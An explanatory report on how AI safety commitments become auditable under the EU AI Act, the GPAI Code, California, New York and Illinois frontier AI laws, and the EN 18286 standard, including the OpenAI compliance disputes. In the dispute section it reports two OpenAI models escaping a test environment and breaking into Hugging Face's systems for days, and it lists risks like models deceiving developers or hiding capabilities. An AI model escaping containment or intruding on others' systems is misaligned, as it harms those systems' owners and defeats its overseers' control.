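# How regulations and technical standards turn AI safety commitments into auditable evidence

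## From a safety promise to a record that can be checked

AI safety compliance means showing, with records that outsiders can inspect, that a company building AI meets the law and keeps its published promises. Most of its methods come from older fields. Makers of medical devices, for instance, have long used quality management systems, which are documented policies, roles and procedures for ensuring that products meet requirements. Regulators and standards bodies are now adapting these methods to AI, including the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

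Before lawmakers acted, large AI developers had begun to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. Each framework is a set of safety commitments, which are statements of what the company will do to keep a system safe. A reader cannot tell from the framework alone whether the company keeps any of these commitments. In 2025, California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation. New York lawmakers repeated the finding almost word for word in a bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed the following January.

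### Laws, standards, codes and company policies

A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2, consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider is the body that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Act therefore covers a San Francisco laboratory that supplies its model to customers in Paris.

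A technical standard is an agreed description of how to do something, published by a standards body. Nobody has to follow one unless a law or contract requires it, but EU law gives companies a good reason to. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act (2024), a provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the European Commission's request, gets a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard. Regulators then assume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use its own technical solution instead, but this takes more documentation. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard on quality management for providers of AI systems, requires such a provider to justify the choice in its technical documentation and supply objective evidence that it meets each legal requirement.

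Codes of practice sit between the two. Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code), with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but loses this easier way to prove that it meets them. Under Article 55 of the Act, a provider of the most capable models that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose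 AI Code of Practice* (2025).

A company's policy ordinarily binds only its own staff. But state laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that violates its own policy may also be breaking the law.

The three state laws are closely similar. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that California's Act mirrored a measure then pending in New York. By the summer of 2026, the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the common template as a de facto national standard. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex), postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because of difficulties with technical standards. It left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office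 has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Regime | Who must comply | Dates | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models on the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Wilson Sonsini |
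| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and professional users of AI in listed sensitive uses (remote biometric identification is one) or in regulated products | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products | EUR-Lex |
| California SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model; heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
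| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

In December 2026, then, a frontier developer answers to the EU's general-purpose rules and to California. The other dates are still ahead.

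### One promise, followed to the end

Suppose a developer states on its website, "We test every new model for help with biological weapons before release." Turning that promise into something an outsider could rely on involves seven stages: the commitment itself, a requirement, a control, a record, an audit test, a finding and a correction.

At the first link in the chain, the only document is the web page. An auditor would struggle to apply it because its terms are undefined. It is unclear whether a retrained version of last year's model is "new", whether "release" covers the months when the company's own engineers use the model before customers do, and how much "help" is too much, given that some is already available in a university library. A careless company could publish the same sentence as a careful one, and even two departments of the careful company could interpret it differently.

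Somebody has to settle those questions in writing to produce a requirement, which CEN-CENELEC's draft defines as a need or expectation that is "stated and obligatory". Lawmakers have already settled a few. In the California text that AGORA reproduces, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The text limits biological risk to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon, and excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. In Europe, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to elicit dangerous behaviour. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that providers should evaluate a model, particularly before they first place it on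 the market.

The company fills in the rest with an internal rule. For example, it might bar anyone outside the company from using a model, or any version whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) have changed, until one of two conditions is met. Either the biosecurity team has run the current test protocol on that exact version and the score is below the threshold, or the head of safety has approved specific safeguards. The company records this rule in its safety framework or an internal register of requirements. An auditor can then ask where the threshold came from, who may change it, and which legal duty the rule is meant to fulfill.

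A rule needs a control, a repeatable action or technical measure that carries it out. The two controls here are the test and a release gate, a step in the company's publishing software that halts a launch unless someone has attached an approved test result. The documents are the test procedure, which lists the cases in order and gives set-up instructions, and the gate's settings. An auditor would ask who can override the gate, whether an override leaves a record, and whether the testers used the bare model or one whose safety filters might have hidden what it can do. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, a procedure need not be written down, and some good testing probably happens that way, but an auditor who arrives a year later would then have only the staff's recollections.

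Every run of the test should leave a record containing an identifier for the exact model file, the protocol version, the dates, the raw outputs, the score and the name of whoever approved the result. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires providers to protect such records from improper use and loss of integrity, control their versions and retain them for a set period. Providers must also write the documentation of the quality system "for an audience of auditors". Each item removes a particular doubt. Without the file identifier, nobody can show that the company released the same model the team tested. If anyone can edit the dates, the report could have been written after launch.

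The auditor can start with a list of everything the company released that year, drawn from billing or server logs that the safety team does not control, and look for a matching test report for each release. This is better than starting with the reports, which would not reveal a release that has none. The working papers set out which logs the auditor used, which releases they sampled and what they compared, so that a second auditor could repeat the exercise.

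Suppose the logs show nine releases. Eight have a matching report dated before the release. The ninth is a version that the company retrained on scientific papers for a pharmaceutical customer and released without its own report, relying on the parent model's. Since the written rule covers any version with changed weights, this is a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), and the auditor records it as a finding in the audit report. If the company had published only the sentence on its website, the auditor would have no finding and could only argue about whether the ninth model was "new".

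The company should test the ninth model at once, but that repairs only one case. Corrective action in CEN-CENELEC's draft means eliminating the cause of a nonconformity so that it does not recur, which requires finding the cause first. Perhaps the gate looked up test results by model name, and the retrained version had kept its parent model's name. The company changes the gate to look up the file identifier instead, and opens a corrective-action record with the cause, the change, the person responsible and the date. Some weeks later, a staff member deliberately feeds the gate a mislabelled file, confirms that the gate stops it, and adds the result to the record. That result is the entry to ask for, because a ticket can be closed even if the fix doesn't work.

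### Does the procedure exist, did people follow it, did it work?

An audit can answer any of these three questions, but a good answer to one may help little with the next. An auditor only needs to see the test protocol and the rule behind it to confirm that the hypothetical company has a procedure. The auditor can then compare releases with reports to check whether people followed it, which they did eight times out of nine.

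It is much harder to establish whether the procedure worked. A company can run a useless test on every model, on time and fully documented. If the test is a multiple-choice quiz in microbiology, a low score may reveal little about whether the model could talk a novice through laboratory work. Evidence that the test works has to come from outside the procedure. The auditor could have the team run its protocol on a model that specialists already know to be dangerous, and see whether the test flags it. Or independent biologists could spend a week trying to get help from a model that passed. The draft standard makes nearly the same distinction between verification and validation. In CEN-CENELEC's vocabulary, verification confirms with objective evidence that a product or process meets its specified requirements, while validation also covers whether those requirements are adequate for the purpose.

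Readers of an audit need to know which question it addresses. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first to mandate independent "safety audits of frontier AI models", but the auditor's task is narrower than certifying that the models are safe. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, and to describe any material deviations. This mostly means checking whether procedures exist and whether people follow them. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which could include whether they work, depending on how auditors interpret the requirement.

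### Who does the auditing

An internal audit, or first-party audit, is one that an organisation carries out on itself. Under CEN-CENELEC's definition, the audit is still internal if a developer hires a consultancy to run it, because the consultancy acts on the developer's behalf. Internal auditors usually know the systems well and can look at almost anything, but they report to the management whose work they are judging.

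Customers do second-party audits, normally under a right in their contract. If the pharmaceutical company in the example had asked for the test report on its own version of the model, it would have found the gap straight away. It would have had no reason, and probably no right, to look at the other eight releases.

In an independent, or third-party, audit, the auditor belongs to neither side. Independence requires safeguards because the developer generally still chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require such audits.

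A regulator can act on the faults it finds, whereas an auditor can only record them. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to request documents or access to a model, and in serious cases it can ask the provider to withdraw the model from the market, according to Wilson Sonsini.

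## Laws that bind AI companies to their published safety frameworks

A company that ignores its own published safety policy is not necessarily breaking the law, so a regulator needs a law it can enforce. California, New York and Illinois let each large developer write its own safety rules, then legally bind the developer to them. The EU gives providers a general duty to control severe risks and asks them to show how they meet it.

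### How a company's own rules become binding

The central sentence is nearly the same in all three state laws. In the California text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering its frontier models. Writing the framework creates a text that an enforcer can quote, and publishing it lets outsiders compare it with what the company does. Implementing and complying overlap, but implementing presumably means putting the staff, tools and procedures in place, while complying means following the procedures every time.

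The developer must also not make materially false or misleading statements about how it implements or complies with its framework, and any such statement is itself a violation.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has published its rule that the biosecurity team must test any version with changed weights. It broke its framework, and therefore state law, when it released the ninth model untested. If it then announces that it tested every release, it has probably broken the law again. But if its framework had required tests only for "major new models", the same release might have been legal. The law leaves the company to decide how often to test, and the company can change its rule later if it publishes the new version with a justification.

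The frameworks deal only with catastrophic risk, which the statutes define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A company's promises about medical advice or children's accounts would normally fall outside the framework, although other laws may cover them.

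### What a framework must cover

All three laws list the same ten topics, four of which concern the decision to go ahead with a model. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies in response, and how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risks of that internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

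Two topics involve outsiders: how the developer incorporates technical standards and industry best practice, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations. The law firm comparison *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes the passage on third parties as "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer could therefore cover that topic by stating that it rarely uses outside evaluators.

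The other four topics are about running the company. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and what internal governance ensures that people follow the procedures. It must also explain how the developer updates the framework and decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

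None of the statutes sets a threshold or names a test. A company could define its thresholds as numerical scores on a named test or as "significant help to novices", and the scores would be far easier to audit. The New York State Senate text is slightly stricter than the other two states' laws. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" them. New York also gives an office in its Department of Financial Services general power to write implementing rules, which could eventually specify how much detail is enough.

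| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic, from 2028 |
| Format of risk summaries | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Machine-readable |
| Registration with the state | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
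| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### Transparency reports, redactions and penalties

A framework describes what a company does in general, so the laws also require a record for each model. When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize the risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework.

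Companies may include all this in a system card, the document on capabilities and safety that many already publish with a new model. A reader can then look in the system card for the result that matches each line of the framework. The Illinois General Assembly requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", which should make such comparisons quicker across many models.

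Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe what kind of information was removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and the company must keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator who later obtains the original can check whether a redaction was justified or was used to hide a poor test result.

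The ban on false statements has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement is not protected. The exception covers only statements. If a company honestly misreads its framework and skips a required test, it may escape liability for saying that it complied, but the text contains no similar defence for skipping the test.

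Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York originally set its maximums ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, before lawmakers moved them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face one. The California text does not define what counts as a single violation, so the total penalty may depend on whether a court counts each model, each missing document or each day. The penalty clauses name only large frontier developers, so they set no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that breaches its duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

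### The European route

In the EU, a provider has the same legal duties regardless of what it has written in its own safety policy, even if that policy is vague. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

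The GPAI Code breaks these duties into steps. It is not a law, and departing from it does not automatically breach the Act. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and providers can rely on it until a harmonised standard exists. Signing it does not create a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can give. But the Commission said in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models that it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so a signatory that departs from it loses its main evidence of compliance. Under Article 101, the Commission also considers a provider's commitments under a code when setting a fine.

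Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter must write a Framework, much as the American laws require, but the Code specifies more of its content. Each company chooses its own risk tiers, the levels of danger that call for particular safeguards. It must define these tiers in measurable terms, base them on what models can do, and justify them. It must always assess four risks: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the Framework.

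For each model, the signatory also sends the Office a Model Report. The most useful part for an auditor is the justification for going ahead with the model. The signatory must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

The company in the earlier example might argue that its model is acceptable because it scored well below the biosecurity threshold with ordinary prompting. It would then have to admit that this argument would fail if customers could retrain the model on laboratory data, or if somebody found a prompting method that sharply raised the score. An inspector could check those conditions a year later. If the company has since begun to sell retraining to customers, it needs a new argument. The public may see little of this, since the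 Code requires signatories to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let the Commission, working through the AI Office, check what a provider tells it. Under Article 91, it can request the documents that the Act requires and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Access can be through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

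Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments there, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision. This resembles the American technique, except that a regulator examines the promise before it becomes binding.

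Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, refusing access to a model, or giving the Commission misleading information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only four months old, so there is little practice by which to judge them. The Act does not require the Commission to announce its requests for documents, so outsiders may not learn about the earliest uses.

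### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over California's law began five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating severe risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model deserved this rating, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests, which covered hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI could not rule out the High level, so it applied the associated safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

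The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had left out another set of safeguards, those against misalignment, in which a model might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its capabilities. The watchdog argued that the framework required these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

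OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the policy. It had stated in the system card that a High cybersecurity rating calls for the extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long stretches. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the intent. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

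The Midas Project argues that the promise requires the safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had itself applied to this model. OpenAI argues that the model must also have long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this autonomy, and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

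OpenAI was uncertain about the model's capabilities in both cybersecurity and autonomy. It applied safeguards for cybersecurity because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but withheld them for autonomy because the model had not demonstrated one. A framework that specified what to do when a test is inconclusive would have left much less room for dispute.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex has followed. The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two newer models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). The incident is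 good evidence that the newer models had long-range autonomy, but it provides little evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also defines its "Critical" level loosely. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches this level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach it by finding previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the Hugging Face attack, but conceded that the flaws the models used might not be severe enough.

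In September the Midas Project made a further allegation that is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework, in which it committed to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of the four risks listed in the GPAI Code. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for three later releases: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

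OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices match regulatory requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for loss of control. This leaves a gap regardless of what "in conjunction with" means. If OpenAI assigned a tier for that risk, California's law appears to require a summary of the result in the transparency report. If it assigned none, it appears to have skipped a step in its own framework.

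OpenAI's answer also raises the question of which document the law binds it to. The February complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework, which Nolan's July article described as a voluntary commitment. The statute defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the title a company gives a document may not determine whether the law covers it.

### Do self-written rules reward vagueness?

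Companies that risk fines for breaking their own safety commitments have a reason to keep them vague. OpenAI's two disputes suggest that this incentive is real. In February, the company could defend itself by pointing to ambiguous wording. In September, critics could easily check its definite promise of numbered tiers, which it seemed to have broken. A lawyer advising another developer might well conclude that it should promise less. Johnston described the law's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

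Another criticism is that nobody routinely checks whether companies comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California's law has no systematic way to verify this, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The OpenAI disputes have closely fitted that prediction, since a small nonprofit compared public documents and a magazine reported what it found.

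The main defence of the approach is called "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may entrench bad policy, but that waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, lawmakers trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers use the findings to write better rules.

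On this view, a weak framework still has some value, because it shows legislators what a company was unwilling to promise. Another argument for self-written rules is that the realistic alternative may have been no rules at all. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills, finds that the most demanding proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

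The defence is persuasive about why companies should write the first draft, but weaker on verification, which in California still depends heavily on outsiders noticing a problem. Singer and colleagues partly concede this, saying that California has yet to decide how detailed frameworks should be and must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One author works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser works at OpenAI.

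The law already limits how vague a framework can be. A framework that omits any of the ten topics does not comply, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies even if a company has promised little. New York goes further by requiring detail and keeping the power to make rules, as will Illinois when its audit requirement begins in 2028. The European approach removes more of the incentive to be vague, because a provider with a vague Framework must still satisfy the AI Office that it has controlled the risk.

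### Enforcement under general consumer law

Older laws can cover some of the same conduct. California's Act says that its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies, so an attorney general can use both. At the end of September 2026, the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had demanded information from OpenAI in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

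The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine about harm to the community at large, and a court can apply it without deciding what a company's safety framework means.

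The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also widening a probe into OpenAI and other developers at the start of October, according to reports described in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2026). An investigation does not mean that the agency has found a violation.

The FTC has a general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. Since the late 1990s the agency has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it could treat broken safety policies in much the same way. For example, it could act against a chatbot company that advertises that it tests every model for dangerous behaviour and then skips the tests, even if the company were too small for the state laws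 to apply or the danger fell far short of a catastrophe.

The FTC's power over deceptive claims is weaker in other respects. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It typically obtains an order instead, and the company faces penalties if it violates that order. The FTC would also have to show that the claim could mislead consumers, who may never have read a technical framework. General consumer law also does not require a company to publish a safety framework. If a company promised nothing, the FTC would have no statement to compare with its conduct, though it could still try to prove that the conduct was unfair.

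## Technical standards that turn legal duties into checkable requirements

A company can be willing to obey a law without knowing what compliance requires. Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to run a quality management system. It lists thirteen things the quality management system must cover, including procedures for testing the AI system before, during and after development. But it does not specify what a test plan should contain or how good a result has to be, so two honest companies could do very different amounts of work.

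EN 18286:2026, the first European standard for the Act, breaks Article 17 into requirements that an auditor can check one at a time. National standards bodies sell the final text; the British edition is BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that developed it, circulated a draft for comment in October 2025. The draft is free to read, but its wording may differ from the published version.

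### From a legal duty to a numbered clause

The verbs in a standard have fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "can" a possibility, so a provider that ignores every "should" still conforms.

Under clause 8.4 of CEN-CENELEC's draft, the provider "shall define and document testing plans and test procedures" that suit the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The plans must include numerical limits or another verifiable measure for accepting a result, and must set out the test conditions so that somebody else can reproduce them. The provider must finish validating the system before putting it on the market and must keep written evidence of the results.

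Suppose the maker of the applicant-ranking software tests it on old applications that experienced recruiters have already judged. The company's plan requires the software to put at least 90% of the qualified applicants in the top half of the list. An auditor can ask for the plan, check that the company chose the 90% threshold before it ran the test, and run the test again. If the software scored 84% and the company released it without addressing the shortfall, the auditor can record a nonconformity.

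But the company chose the 90% itself, because the draft requires the provider to commit to a number and does not specify which. If the company had chosen 60%, it would also have had a numerical limit, and the auditor would have had to argue about whether that limit suited the purpose.

The first three of the draft's ten clauses cover its scope, references and definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements. An annex matches the requirements to the points of Article 17. Several requirements concern named roles, changes to systems, records and incidents, and the table shows some of the others.

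| Article 17(1) requires | Draft clause | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4, 9.3 | The legal requirements that apply, and the route the provider chose for each |
| (d) Examination, test and validation procedures | 8.4 | Test plans with acceptance limits, and the results |
| (f) Data management | 8.5 | Procedures for acquiring, labelling, storing and destroying data |
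| (g) Risk management | 8.1 | A risk management system that meets Article 9 of the Act |
| (j) Communication with authorities | 7.3 | The procedure for answering an authority's request in time |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 | The criteria for choosing suppliers, and later re-evaluations of them |

Clause 4.4 goes beyond Article 17 by requiring the provider to plan how each AI system will meet the Act's "essential requirements", which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each requirement, the provider chooses one or more of four routes: a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, a common specification (technical rules adopted by the Commission), another standard, or its own technical solution.

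A provider that takes either official route only has to record which requirements it has met that way. One that takes another route must justify it with objective evidence and list the requirements that no harmonised standard or common specification fully covers. The same applies if a harmonised standard covers a requirement only in part. As an example of another route, the draft describes a company that makes AI fall detectors and develops its own method from a detailed risk assessment of that use.

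ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, includes customer expectations in its definition of quality. CEN-CENELEC's draft limits quality to fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this definition, software that ranks job applicants is of poor quality if nobody can oversee it in the way the Act requires, even if recruiters like how quickly it works. This makes the auditor's job simpler, because customer satisfaction cannot offset a legal failing, but it also means that a provider can achieve quality by doing only the legal minimum.

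### What the presumption of conformity covers

The Official Journal has cited EN 18286, so complying with the standard now creates a presumption of conformity. Regulators can still act if they find that a system breaks the Act or endangers people.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The presumption of conformity lasts only while the standard is cited in the Journal. The European Commission says that the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and that the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

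Following EN 18286 does not create a presumption of conformity with all of Article 17 either. In the draft's annex, the entry for risk management applies only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9, which a separate standard covers. The annex marks Article 17(2), which lets providers scale their quality system to their size, as "not covered", so a start-up gets no presumption that it has simplified its system by the right amount.

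It is also unclear whether the presumption extends to Article 17 at all. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) of the Act applies it to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which concern the AI system itself. Article 17 is in Section 3, among the provider's other obligations. In its request for the standards, the European Commission also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, all in Section 2. On a literal reading, then, the presumption would cover very little of EN 18286, because everything in the draft's annex except a line on technical documentation corresponds to duties outside Section 2.

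The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, suggests a broader reading. It adds a paragraph to Article 40(2) directing the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. The paragraph refers to a presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations in "Chapter III, Sections 2 and 3", so lawmakers evidently assumed that a standard could give a presumption for Section 3. But they did not change the wording of Article 40(1), so the matter is not settled.

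In practice, a provider that follows EN 18286 is probably safe with regulators, since the Commission chose to cite the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a clearer route for companies to show conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17". A court that took Article 40(1) literally could still treat conformity with the standard as no more than good evidence. Article 17 will not apply until December 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before then.

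None of this gives frontier model developers, as such, a presumption of conformity. The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, and the GPAI Code remains the main official route for general-purpose models. A frontier developer would need EN 18286 only if it also supplied a high-risk system, for example by selling its own recruitment tool.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 differs

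In 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against it, and some AI developers hold certificates.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard adapts several passages from ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex to the draft matches most of the chapters in the two standards. The annex lists no ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart for the draft's strategy for regulatory compliance or for its chapter on operation and control, which covers changes to AI systems, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. A few passages in that chapter still come from ISO/IEC 42001.

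A bigger difference is who sets the goals. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation writes its own AI policy and sets its own objectives. It must take legal requirements into account, but the standard is meant for use in every country, so it cannot specify what Article 17 requires. In the European draft, a quality objective is a measurable goal for ensuring that the provider consistently meets regulatory requirements. A company could make "answer every complaint within two days" an objective under either standard, but under the draft it would have to connect that goal to a legal duty.

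The two also differ in scope. An ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers how an organisation, or whichever part of it the organisation chooses, develops or uses AI in general. The draft requires the provider to determine which AI systems its quality management system covers, so an auditor can check whether the applicant-ranking software is one of them.

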